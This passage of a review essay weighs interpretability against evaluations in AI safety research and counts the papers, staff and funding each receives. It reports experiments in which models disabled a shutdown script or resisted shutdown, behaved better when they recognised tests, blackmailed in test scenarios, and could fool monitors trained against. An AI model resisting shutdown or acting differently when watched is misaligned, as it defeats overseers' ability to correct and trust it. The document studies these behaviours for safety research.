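So modest, tractable work looks about 25 times more valuable to someone who thinks the chance of success is 50% than to someone who thinks it is 1%. Some of the disagreement over streetlighting may therefore come from disagreement about how bad the situation is. Yudkowsky, who expects disaster, is consistent in seeing little value in such work. Shah allows for exceptions. If alignment is almost certain either to go well or to fail, and nobody knows which, small improvements achieve little even though the overall odds look middling.

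### How an experiment exposes a false belief

The argument from error correction is that a field improves by finding its mistakes, so researchers should prefer work that can reveal them. In a Google DeepMind investigation, for example, researchers gave a model maths problems in a computer terminal and warned it that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown before it had finished them all. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

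1. One belief about this behaviour is that the model wants to survive. That would explain what the researchers saw.
2. Another is that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. That explains the behaviour equally well, so someone reasoning only from what the model had done could go on believing either.
3. The two beliefs predict different things if the instructions say plainly that the shutdown takes priority over the maths. A confused model should now comply, while a model bent on survival should still resist at least some of the time.
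4. The researchers changed the instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

A good writer could have produced a long, alarming essay based on the survival story, and nothing in the original behaviour would have contradicted it. People check conceptual arguments by looking for gaps and counterexamples, but if the author and readers share a false assumption, they have little reason to question it. An experiment can contradict their prediction even when they all share the assumption behind it.

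The shutdown result has limits. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so a finding about one model may not hold for others. A deceptive model that could detect the test would also have complied, so the experiment can't distinguish such a model from a harmless one.

Shah applied the same reasoning to interpretability in 2023, in a comment under Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He wanted researchers to use their tools on practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model. A task "keeps you honest", he wrote, because people who have misunderstood the model will fail at it. He didn't claim that interpretability would beat other methods at these tasks. He also mentioned colleagues who disagreed because they thought that pursuing practical tasks might leave the field's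 fundamental problems unaddressed.

### Amodei's race

Error correction breaks down when a system can hide its failures, the problem that made Wentworth's Carol turn back. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers this a reason to work on interpretability. His 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* compares testing a model's behaviour for deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. If researchers could see deceitful planning inside the model, they would again have the feedback they need to correct it.

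Amodei's long-run aim is something like a medical scan that would detect tendencies to lie or seek power, and weaknesses that users could exploit to get around a model's safeguards. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his own dates, interpretability could reach this point three or more years after such systems arrive. He wanted more researchers to join the field, and he supported controls on chip exports to China partly because a lead of one or two years would give democracies some time to spend on interpretability, though not enough to close a three-year gap.

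Amodei replies that the race isn't all or nothing, since every advance makes it easier to diagnose a model's problems. Anthropic set the nearer goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. As a sign of progress, he describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others looked for it. More than one team found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. He acknowledges that a gap remains between theory and practical value. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the features Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet would be only about 3% of the total.

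Amodei's urgency is a good argument that a working scan would be very valuable. It is weaker evidence about whether one more researcher would bring the scan forward by enough to matter, which a funder comparing agendas needs to know. Amodei also has a commercial interest, and he writes openly that Anthropic hopes to gain an advantage from interpretability in industries where customers need explanations.

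### Uses nobody could list in advance

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie reviewed the theories of impact for interpretability and found most of them unconvincing. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thought this was the wrong way to judge new science. In a comment on the post, he asked readers to imagine describing the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, or Galileo having to justify astronomy by its practical value. Ngo considers interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of how deep learning works, and he thinks that is reason enough to do it.

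In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Stanford researcher Christopher Potts (2025) lists fields that people once thought obscure, including number theory, which later led to modern encryption, and neural networks themselves. Such lists include only the fields that succeeded, so to estimate the odds for interpretability, one would also have to count the obscure fields that stayed obscure. Potts also cites theoretical physics before the atomic bomb, which shows that an unforeseen use need not be a good one. Someone in the discussion of the Google DeepMind post made a related point, asking whether open-ended curiosity wasn't what had driven AI progress and its dangers.

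Another reply to Segerie, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, describes concretely how the science might succeed. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking every crystal in the steel, because the small-scale details affect the large structure only through a few quantities such as heat and strain. If neural networks have separate levels like this, deception would belong to a high one. Perhaps only a couple of high-level behaviours are active at each word, so checking every word for deception could take little compute. This would avoid Hendrycks's objection that models are too complex to explain from the bottom up, because nobody would need to explain the lower levels.

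Nobody has shown that models are built this way, and the essay's author doesn't consider any of its hopeful stories more than 50% likely. The essay uses them to argue that some fundamental research is worth doing, and leaves open whether the community has overinvested in certain kinds. Ngo went further and agreed with Segerie that people were probably putting too much weight on interpretability, judging by how many junior researchers were choosing it.

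The possibility of unforeseen uses is therefore a reason to continue some interpretability research even if every particular theory of impact fails, but a much weaker reason to keep the area at its present size. It also gives little support to evaluations. Ngo said in the Google DeepMind discussion that mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations (the mathematical theory of what an agent is) were about the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. He was unsure whether evaluations did good or harm. Someone defending both areas has to defend evaluations on the grounds of error correction, and Potts's view supports that argument better. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make the model misbehave. He would work on interpretability for the long term, when those tests began to fail.

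Two of Segerie's objections in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* were that interpretability can help people build stronger models, and that training a model against an interpretability tool partly trains it to fool the tool. Shah commented that both seem to apply to any technique for building aligned models. A reader who accepts them should therefore oppose most alignment research, not just interpretability. But Shah didn't address Segerie's claim that reading a model's written reasoning gives the same protection for less effort, which is a comparison between interpretability and another method.

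### The pragmatic programme

The Google DeepMind team built its programme around comparisons of this kind. It had spent years trying to fully reverse-engineer networks, had been disappointed with the results, and had turned to problems it thought mattered for safety. Its method for a focused project is roughly as follows.

1. Choose a "North Star", a stepping-stone goal that would help advanced AI go well.
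2. Choose a proxy task, which researchers can measure on today's models. The team's criterion is whether success would really persuade you that you had moved closer to the goal.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning, probing or steering.
4. Develop something more complicated only if those fail, and compare it with them.

The team's main example is evaluation awareness. The goal is to stop models acting differently when tested, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a model that already shows it. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting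 prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The direction itself might have contained something that caused misbehaviour. The DeepMind team doubts this but says researchers have to check for it.

Researchers on exploratory projects have more freedom to follow their curiosity, but only for a set period, ideally about two weeks. They then look for a proxy task on which their insight makes a difference. If they can't find one, the team advises them to stop or to extend the period at most once. A group that gets an answer every two weeks can try 26 approaches in a year, compared with two for a group that needs six months for each.

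The Google DeepMind rules are a fairly direct answer to the charge that researchers get credit for attractive output. Under these rules, a feature whose display suggests that it represents evaluation awareness is weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that steering with a direction built from test-related prompts changes how often the model blackmails someone. The team admits that interpretability researchers, itself included, are biased towards fancy and intellectually satisfying techniques, and the comparison with simple methods is meant to catch that bias. The team also stopped treating an autoencoder's reconstruction error as a measure of progress, because nobody could say what a given error meant for safety.

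A proxy task still yields a number, which outsiders can read at least as easily as a feature display. The programme leaves interpretability as legible as before, but is meant to make the legible results track something valuable.

### Where feedback and curiosity conflict

If the most valuable results are those whose uses nobody can foresee, a rule that stops projects with no proxy task after two weeks will stop some of the best ones. Ngo, who had defended interpretability against Segerie, raised this objection in the discussion of the Google DeepMind post. He doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them, and he thought that considering only plans expected to work within ten years would have made things worse.

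Ngo distinguishes scientific approaches to alignment, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, from engineering approaches, which try to make models better behaved without that understanding. He also sees a lot of work that mainly persuades politicians and company leaders. He says ambitious interpretability was aiming at science, while pragmatic interpretability aims at engineering and may drift towards persuasion. For example, suppressing evaluation awareness could help fix a model, or it could become a way to produce better evidence to show officials. But he called pragmatic interpretability more principled than most of the work he was criticising.

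The Google DeepMind team concedes that undirected research might produce the most important insights, and says its members disagree about how much of it to do. But it expects curiosity-driven work to be over-represented because researchers enjoy it, so it thinks an additional researcher should probably move towards pragmatism. The team also gives a lot of weight to the possibility that transformative AI arrives within two to five years, and a breakthrough after that may be too late to help.

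The Google DeepMind team's own showcase, the work on Sonnet 4.5, makes the conflict harder to dismiss. Jack Lindsey, whose group at Anthropic did that work, finds objective tasks useful for checking final results but not especially helpful along the way. The evaluation-awareness project began when his group wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The Google DeepMind team attributes this success to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and doubts that most readers have either. That may be right, but it means the programme is advice for typical researchers, who may produce a disproportionately small share of breakthroughs.

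Ngo broadened his criticism in *What just happened?* (2026), a history of how alignment researchers helped to build more capable AI. He argues that people can nearly always find some scenario in which the work they already want to do is useful on the margin. This is a serious problem for the argument from tractability, because Carol cites "useful marginal progress" when she turns back to an easier problem. Ngo prefers research that rewards deep investigation, and he praises the early interpretability work of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic as valuable science. But a researcher can use curiosity as an excuse just as easily, since nobody can show that a project has no unforeseeable uses.

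In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger Yogesh says he thinks the pragmatic programme combines the disadvantages of both approaches. Researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, then have to compete with methods that skip that work. They are supposed to both understand the model and improve some measure of its behaviour, but projects survive or fail according to the measure. One of his examples is a technique in which a language model describes another model's activations in words. The description may help with monitoring, but nobody can trace which part of the activations produced it, and it may describe thoughts that the activations don't contain.

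A partial answer is that a proxy task can test understanding itself, for instance by asking researchers to predict what an intervention will do or to uncover a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a model. If a simple method still keeps winning, it may be the better method. Yogesh is right to call this a trap only if interpretability would have overtaken the simple methods with more time. His argument resembles the case for protecting a young industry until it can compete, and some young industries never become competitive.

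### When the proxy comes loose from the goal

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it their target. The Google DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. Suppose a test contains 100 lies and the model admits to 90 of them, so this detector scores 90%. Another detector, which picks up some deeper sign of lying, catches 60% of lies whatever the model writes. A researcher who goes by the score will choose the first detector, which will catch no lies from a model that never admits to lying.

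The team responds that researchers should keep looking for flaws in their own proxies. They should ask how a method could succeed at the task but fail at the goal, try it on different data, and change the task when it no longer tracks the goal. Testing the bad detector on a new set of lies without admissions would immediately show that it fails.

Somebody has to think of making that set, however. The goal usually concerns future models, which the Google DeepMind team says researchers can rarely study directly, so they can't check whether the proxy still matches the real thing. They have to imagine how a more capable model might lie, and that conceptual work gives no quick feedback. Researchers can therefore correct mistakes well within a proxy task, but are much less able to correct a poor choice of task.

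The rules for exploratory projects add a further risk because they let researchers pick the proxy task after they have had their insight. With only one extension before they have to give up, they will be tempted to choose a task that the insight will pass. The team knows that people can cheat this way. In one project it supervised, researchers found features that seemed to track whether a model knew facts about a person or thing, and steering with them changed whether the model answered or said it didn't know. The team notes that many steering directions could disrupt those answers for uninteresting reasons, but it took this result seriously because the search that found the features had made no reference to refusing to answer. An outsider who saw only the success rate would not have known how the features were found.

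## Whether legibility is itself part of the safety value

Ngo complained that a lot of alignment work mainly persuades politicians and company leaders. Some people who test AI models would answer that persuading them is the point. Executives, officials and voters decide what companies may build and release, and they can act only on evidence they understand, so a result's legibility is part of how it makes people safer. Wei Dai starts from a similar belief about leaders but argues that if they hold back a system until somebody has solved the problems they understand, solving those problems brings its release closer, whatever else is still wrong with it.

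### From a result to a decision

Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, gives perhaps the clearest statement of the first view in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023). *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a hostile essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, quotes two ways Apollo hoped to reduce risk. An evaluation could identify a dangerous system before it has the chance to do damage. A demonstration could also show people in power how serious the alignment problem is and convince them to propose safety rules or slow AI progress.

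The first route could work even if only a few engineers inside a company understood the result, but the second could not. A researcher who found the same misbehaviour by a method nobody else could follow might be just as right, but would have little hope of persuading a minister. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, also wanted evidence that could change minds. According to *Open Phil Releases RFPs for LLM Benchmarks and Forecasting*, it asked for benchmarks that would help researchers who disagreed sharply agree more on whether extreme capabilities and risks were plausible in the near term.

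Outsiders don't always have to follow the evidence themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors check companies' safety claims against confidential information and publish conclusions that even strong sceptics could rely on. The conclusions would be legible even though most of the evidence stayed secret, but their reliability would depend on whether the auditors were trustworthy.

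A result has to get through several steps before it makes anyone safer, and it can fail at each of them.

1. A company has to let evaluators test the model and report what they find. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, did some of its early work under confidentiality agreements. Its chief executive said the staff "didn't have formal authorisation to alert anyone" if something looked worrying.
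2. The test has to pick up the danger. The UK's AI Security Institute says its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it does not aim to designate any system "safe".
3. Somebody with power has to hear about the result and understand it.
4. People have to agree, at least roughly, on what it means.
5. The people with power have to be willing and able to act.
6. What they do has to reduce the risk.

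If each step had a 70% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, only about 12% of results would lead to a helpful decision. Legibility mostly helps with the third and fourth steps. Suppose leaders already understand 95% of the results they see but act on only 20% of those. Making every result clear would increase action by about 5%, while persuading leaders to act on 40% of the results they understand would double it. So legibility adds a lot of safety value only where leaders fail to act because they don't understand the results.

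It is hard to get people to agree on what a result means. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht compares many results to the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. When evaluators report that a model schemed under certain conditions, worried readers focus on the scheming, while sceptics focus on the conditions. He would like more tests of what models tend to do, because these leave less room to object that the testers asked for the bad behaviour. But he thinks the press gives evaluators little reason to be careful, since misbehaviour in 1% of runs makes almost as good a headline as misbehaviour in 50%.

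Kevin Wei (2025), in *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, advises evaluators to consider the policy decision before designing a test, to choose capabilities that would prompt policymakers to act, and to present the result with a concrete account of the risk and a suggested policy. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argue that policy should help to generate evidence as well as draw on it. One way to do that would be to guarantee evaluators access to models.

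Even when everyone understands a result, they may not act on it. When OpenAI's o1 model was new, Leicht worried that companies were releasing models alongside alarming results and that everyone was getting used to doing nothing about them. If the results showed a present danger, he argued, evaluators should have been demanding a halt. If they only showed where the technology was heading, evaluators were using up credibility they would need later by presenting them so dramatically. He wanted each evaluation to lead to a clear recommendation, so that people could later check whether anyone had raised a false alarm.

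The ControlAI adviser attacks the same step in Apollo's plan. The plan assumed regulations that demand outside audits and action on worrying results, but the adviser wrote that no such regulations existed. Commenters replied that some now do, including a European code of practice that calls for external evaluations. They also argued that lawmakers find it easier to require a test that already exists. One compared this with American drug regulation, where a 1962 law made manufacturers prove that their drugs were safe and effective, but only after a disaster and decades of weaker rules. The reply is fair, but it means that a test might get most of its value years later, from a law nobody has written yet. That makes the argument convenient for anyone who has to justify a budget now.

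The adviser objects that routine testing puts the burden of proof on the public to show that a particular system is dangerous, when companies should have to show that their research won't kill everyone. The adviser does not object to legible evidence as such, and ControlAI cites Anthropic's blackmail results and Palisade's report on models resisting shutdown, which make vivid stories.

The last step can also fail, because anyone can use legible evidence. METR's best-known result is a graph of how long a task AI agents can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore*, someone who built one of the tasks behind the graph suspects that it has brought AI companies more investment. In January 2026, for example, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia called the performance of such agents the "one exponential curve to bet on" and extrapolated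 METR's trend to agents that could do a full day of expert work by 2028 and a full year's by 2034. Governments have used the graph too, but the former task-builder suspects that it has probably increased the risk on balance.

A blog post by investors does not show that the graph influenced any investment, and Sequoia might have backed the same companies without it. But the example is a reason not to assume that clear information about AI will help the cautious. The task-builder prefers tests that steer companies in a particular direction, such as tests of how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning, because a company can only improve its score by making the model easier to monitor.

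### Why solving a well-understood problem might do harm

Dai's argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* is about existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. It has three premises.

- Leaders are unlikely to deploy a system, or allow others to, while a problem they understand appears unsolved.
- They may well deploy it despite problems that are obscure to them.
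- Some of the obscure problems could cause an existential catastrophe.

Solving a well-understood problem therefore removes an obstacle to deployment and leaves less time to work on the obscure ones. Dai compares this to making AI more capable, which also brings the danger sooner.

His examples of problems that do hold up releases are models that say they want to exterminate humanity and models that help terrorists build bioweapons. He was reluctant to give examples of obscure problems, because most readers would not understand them or would dismiss them as unreal. Many of the obscure problems are philosophical. One that came up in the discussion is who should decide when and how to change the values of a powerful AI that lets people correct it.

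An example with invented figures illustrates the argument. Suppose leaders understand one problem but not another, and either would be fatal if it were still unsolved at deployment. Each year of research adds five percentage points to the chance that the obscure problem has been solved, starting from zero. Leaders deploy when the understood problem is solved, which takes six years, so humanity has a 30% chance of survival. If extra researchers help solve the understood problem in five years, deployment comes a year earlier, and their successful safety work lowers the chance of survival to 25%.

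If somebody instead explains the obscure problem well enough for leaders to wait for both solutions, humanity survives. Dai therefore considers making an obscure problem legible almost as good as solving it. He ranks it above working on the problem directly, because a solution is unlikely to get into deployed systems if leaders don't see the need for it. Direct work can also become harmful if leaders come to understand the problem while other problems are still obscure. He thinks researchers should then move on, though institutions and careers make that difficult.

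Dai applies the same reasoning to MIRI, which now warns the public about AI takeover. He thinks it focuses too much on that one danger. If someone announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no reason to keep holding back, even though other serious problems remained.

### Legible problems and legible results

Dai's argument is about legible problems, while the critics' complaint is about legible results, and work can involve either one without the other.

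| | Outsiders can easily judge the result | Outsiders can't easily judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaders understand the problem** | A low rate of helping with bioweapons on a standard test | A security team's repairs to prevent theft of a model |
| **Leaders don't understand the problem** | A model that misbehaves in 0% of test runs, but in 8% once researchers suppress its recognition of the test | An argument about how an AI should reason about unsettled moral questions |

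Wentworth's Bob gets funding because his results are visible, whether or not any executive has heard of his problem. Even though nobody outside can see the security team's repairs, Dai would worry about them if the risk of theft were holding up a release.

Dai's advice to make obscure problems legible may also require the visible output that the critics distrust. An executive who has never thought about models recognising tests is more likely to be convinced by the jump from 0% to 8% than by a careful essay on the subject.

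It also matters whether a result exposes a problem or seems to solve it. Scores of 45% and 0% on a test for cheating are equally easy to read, but only the 0% gives leaders a reason to go ahead. Dai's argument therefore counts mainly against work that produces reassuring results. One commenter gave an example from security research. If attacks on models' safeguards keep succeeding and defences keep failing, the published results support more cautious policy, even though the problem is very legible.

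### Whether leaders would wait

The most common reply to Dai was that leaders don't wait. A commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competitive pressure to lead companies to deploy even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. These replies are plausible, but current models may not be dangerous enough for their release to show what leaders would do if the stakes were much higher.

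With the same invented figures, suppose competition forces leaders to deploy after four years regardless. Extra researchers on the understood problem then no longer bring deployment forward. If they raise the chance of solving that problem in time from 50% to 60%, and the obscure problem independently has a 20% chance of being solved in time, humanity's chance of survival rises from 10% to 12%. Their work lowers that chance by five percentage points if leaders wait and raises it by two if they don't, so it does harm on average only if the probability that leaders wait is above about 29%.

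The threshold is this low because I assumed that either problem alone is fatal, so solving one is worth little while the other remains. If I assume instead that each unsolved problem does separate and equally serious damage, the threshold rises to about 67%, because extra work on the understood problem still adds five points of risk if leaders wait but now removes ten if they don't. People who think partial solutions reduce harm should therefore be much less worried by Dai's argument than people who think every problem has to be solved.

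Competitive pressure weakens his positive advice too. If leaders deploy despite problems they understand, explaining one more problem to them won't stop them.

Dai replied that his argument could be limited to problems that are likely to delay deployment. The conclusion then holds, but for far fewer projects. Carlsmith, for example, had joined Anthropic to work on alignment, and Dai had felt unhappy about this before he could explain why. A commenter thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because of a poor specification, the document that sets out how its models should behave. If the commenter is right, then without Carlsmith the specification would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, so Carlsmith's work is legible but does not cause the harm that Dai describes.

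The same commenter argued that the best time to work on a danger is often when it has just become legible, because researchers can then produce it in real models and test remedies. Dai had compared problems assuming they were equally tractable, but legible problems tend to be more tractable. Dai also acknowledged a related argument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that solving an obscure problem may first require solving a legible one. Work on aligning current models might build the skills for aligning much more powerful ones. Dai would ask Christiano whether still more obscure problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

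Several replies worry about something other than lost time. One commenter worried that the methods used on legible problems often make obscure problems worse, and was not much concerned that progress on legible problems would give people unfounded confidence. The commenter's main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models to give answers that people rate highly. Presumably the fear is that such training can also teach a model to hide whatever its raters would dislike. Another commenter thought the danger was that people would believe they could steer when they couldn't, and so accept going faster. Under Dai's definition, a problem only has to *appear* solved for leaders to go ahead, so a bad solution that looks good could be worse than a real one, because both leave less time for other problems but the bad one also leaves the original problem unsolved.

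The commenter who criticised reinforcement learning was also suspicious of any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. Dai answered that the argument against making AI more capable has the same form, since a capable system does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Anyone who accepts that argument can't reject Dai's for its form alone, but they can still think that safety work has larger direct benefits than making AI more capable.

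### Deception under both views

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's new model is deceptive. Researchers build a detector that catches 80% of deceptive models and never flags an honest one. The detector's value depends on what the company's leaders would have done without it.

| What leaders do | Chance of releasing a deceptive model without the detector | Chance with the detector |
|---|---|---|
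| Release the model whatever the detector shows | 20% | 20% |
| Release the model unless they see a warning | 20% | 4% |
| Hold the model back until a detector clears it | 0% while they wait | 4% |

Apollo's hopes fit the second row, where a result that leaders understand prevents most of the bad releases. Dai's worry fits the third, where leaders were already waiting because they feared deception, and stop waiting once they have the detector. Even a perfect detector would do some harm there, since the company would release an honest model before anyone had solved the more obscure problems.

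The 80% figure would itself be uncertain. If the detector caught only 40% of deceptive models, leaders who trusted it would release a deceptive model 12% of the time while believing the figure was 4%. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* gives some reason to expect errors like this. It argues that interpretability has flaws as serious as those of behavioural tests, and that neither can support very confident conclusions. It also argues that including interpretability should still make safeguards better. That supports adding a detector to other precautions, but gives little reason to drop any of them when the detector finds nothing.

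If safety depends on persuading leaders, interpretability is more valuable when it settles arguments about a model's behaviour. When a model blackmails someone in a test, sceptics can blame the artificial set-up, and evidence of what the model was representing internally might answer them. A long technical account that no executive or regulator would use is less valuable on this view, unless it helps engineers fix something. On Dai's view, interpretability that uncovers unfamiliar kinds of failure is more valuable than a tool for certifying that a model is free of deception. Amodei's essay shows that at least one chief executive already understands why deception matters, so a convincing certificate might well speed up a release.

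The persuasion view supports evaluations that are tied to a particular decision and include a recommendation. It gives much less support to another general ranking of models. Dai's reasoning supports new tests for dangers that leaders haven't recognised. It counts much more against tests of familiar dangers that models mostly pass, although such a test could still be worth having if leaders would otherwise release the model without checking.

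Dai also agreed with a commenter that the most important obscure problem may be that leaders don't realise they shouldn't consider only the problems they understand. Evaluators could help by listing, beside every score, the dangers they couldn't test. The AI Security Institute's refusal to call any system safe is a step in that direction, but a disclaimer is much less legible than a score.

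## How many people, papers and dollars go to the two areas

The critics' argument starts from the claim that interpretability and evaluations take a disproportionate share of the people, papers and money in safety research. Several people have tried to count these, with very different results. Interpretability has about twelve times as many conference papers as evaluations, the two areas have roughly the same number of staff, and evaluations have more than ninety times as much money in recorded grants. Much of the difference comes from how each person counted.

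### Papers

In 2026, researchers had a language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences. The model sorted 55,794 papers into four classes and placed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, under AI safety. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields.

| Subfield | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
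| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to make it misbehave) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems that outperform their supervisors) | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
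| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1% |
| Control (getting useful work safely from a model that may be hostile) | 9 | 0.4% |
| Six others | 89 | 4% |

Interpretability is the largest subfield, with 73 papers for every one on control. The number of evaluation papers depends heavily on what counts as an evaluation. Adding red-teaming and tests for scheming, which are also evaluations, raises it from 55 to 375, or 16% of the papers. A benchmark of general ability would presumably count as capabilities research instead. The interpretability count also depends on labels, because the researchers put explainable AI in a separate class and concede that the border between the two is fuzzy.

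The conference count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where a lot of safety work appears. This probably lowers the count for evaluations more than for interpretability. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* notes that a large part of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its system cards, the long documents that companies publish with new models without conference review.

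The gap almost disappears in the catalogue itself, which also includes posts and reports. For the year to November 2025, it lists 202 items under interpretability and 183 under evaluations, including 57 on red-teaming. These totals include duplicates (one testing tool, Petri, appears three times under evaluations alone), but they can't explain why the twelve-to-one ratio at conferences becomes nearly even here. Conference counts alone would therefore make evaluations look like a minor specialty.

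Preprint counts suggest that interpretability grew along with the field and did not crowd out other safety research, even in the years when Segerie and Wentworth were complaining about it. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a history built on a database of events, grants and publications, tracked preprints by keyword. Those on mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders and probing rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025 (coincidentally the same as the conference total). A separate search for all safety preprints found an increase from 351 to 3,813 over the same period. The interpretability count was equivalent to about 20% of the safety count in 2021, 12% in 2024 and 17% in 2025. These percentages are rough because the two searches used different keywords.

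The conference researchers also checked about 2,300 safety papers, those whose full text they could retrieve, for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They verified a link for only around 600. The share fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, which would not change these results much. Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in 120 papers, by far the most of any philanthropic funder.

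Most of the growth in safety papers therefore comes from people outside the safety community. This fits poorly with a simple version of Wentworth's story, in which safety funders keep paying Bob because he has something to show, since safety funders apparently did not pay for most of these papers. University departments and conference reviewers may also prefer visible results, but in that case a safety funder that changed how it judged grants would affect only a small part of the output. The headline figures don't show whether interpretability papers come from outsiders more often than other safety papers do.

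### Staff

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 67 active organisations that do technical safety research, with an estimated 604 full-time staff. McAleese gave each organisation one label. The ten labelled interpretability have 122 staff (20% of the total), and the three labelled evaluations have 100 (17%). Those labelled agent foundations have 8 staff, and those labelled AI control have 11.

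The totals are unreliable mainly because McAleese gives each organisation a single label. All 40 of Anthropic's listed safety staff count as interpretability researchers, although the company also has teams for alignment evaluations, control, red-teaming and safeguards. Without those 40, the interpretability total falls to 82. That total also leaves out Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, because all 30 of the company's listed staff are under "miscellaneous". Nearly a third of the people in the table (190) work at organisations with the miscellaneous label, so the true size of either area could differ a good deal from its listed total.

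The staff numbers are also uncertain. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and research outputs, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. He listed 10 staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. One commenter noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards, and reasoned that the present total might be too low by 50–100%. There is no reason to expect undercounting to affect every area equally, which makes the areas harder to compare. A company that exists to do interpretability is easier to find than a university researcher who works on safety without calling it that.

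The table does show that many of the employers in both areas are new. Of the 82 interpretability staff outside Anthropic, 57 work at six organisations founded in 2024. All three evaluation organisations date from 2023: METR with 31 staff, Apollo Research with 19 and the UK's AI Security Institute with 50.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates how many people work on each agenda, regardless of who employs them. Its ranges add up to 384 to 934 people for its 14 interpretability agendas and 361 to at least 690 for its 12 evaluation agendas. These sums greatly overstate the number of people, because someone who works on three agendas can be counted three times. Nanda is listed under five. The entries for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" have the same range, 30 to 60 people, and name the same ten researchers. The compilers spent only about two hours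 on each entry.

The two areas are nevertheless roughly equal in size in both sources, and large compared with other areas of safety research. Their share of the field is smaller if it includes people who train commercial models to behave well. By the catalogue's estimate, more than 500 people do this "in some sense", mainly at AI companies. Few of them appear in McAleese's table.

The compilers also say that they tried to include early and obscure work but mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". Anyone counting a research field has to start from papers, websites and job titles. A theorist who shares drafts with a few friends and a security engineer who publishes nothing both leave few of these. Legible areas will therefore look bigger in a count than they are, whether or not anybody has rewarded them for being legible. When critics cite the counts as proof of the streetlight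 effect, part of the pattern they see may come from how the counting was done.

### Philanthropic money

Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown so quickly that older figures are out of date. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) made about $400 million in public AI safety grants in 2025 and expects to give around $1 billion in 2026. The bulletin's estimates for all the funders it covers total more than $500 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion for 2026, but they count some money twice when one funder gives through another. Many of the figures are best guesses, and none is broken down by research area.

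*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) gives a partial breakdown for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the smaller funders. It classifies 86% of the fund's roughly $34 million, or about $29 million, as AI funding, based on the websites of the 89 organisations the fund had recommended. The breakdown separates AI from biosecurity but doesn't show how much went to interpretability.

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) found that 68% of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in technical grants in 2024, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. Money for everything else had fallen from about $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million. The author worried that the field would understand very well when dangerous systems appear but have no way to prevent them. This breakdown supports the critics more than any other funding data does, at least on evaluations.

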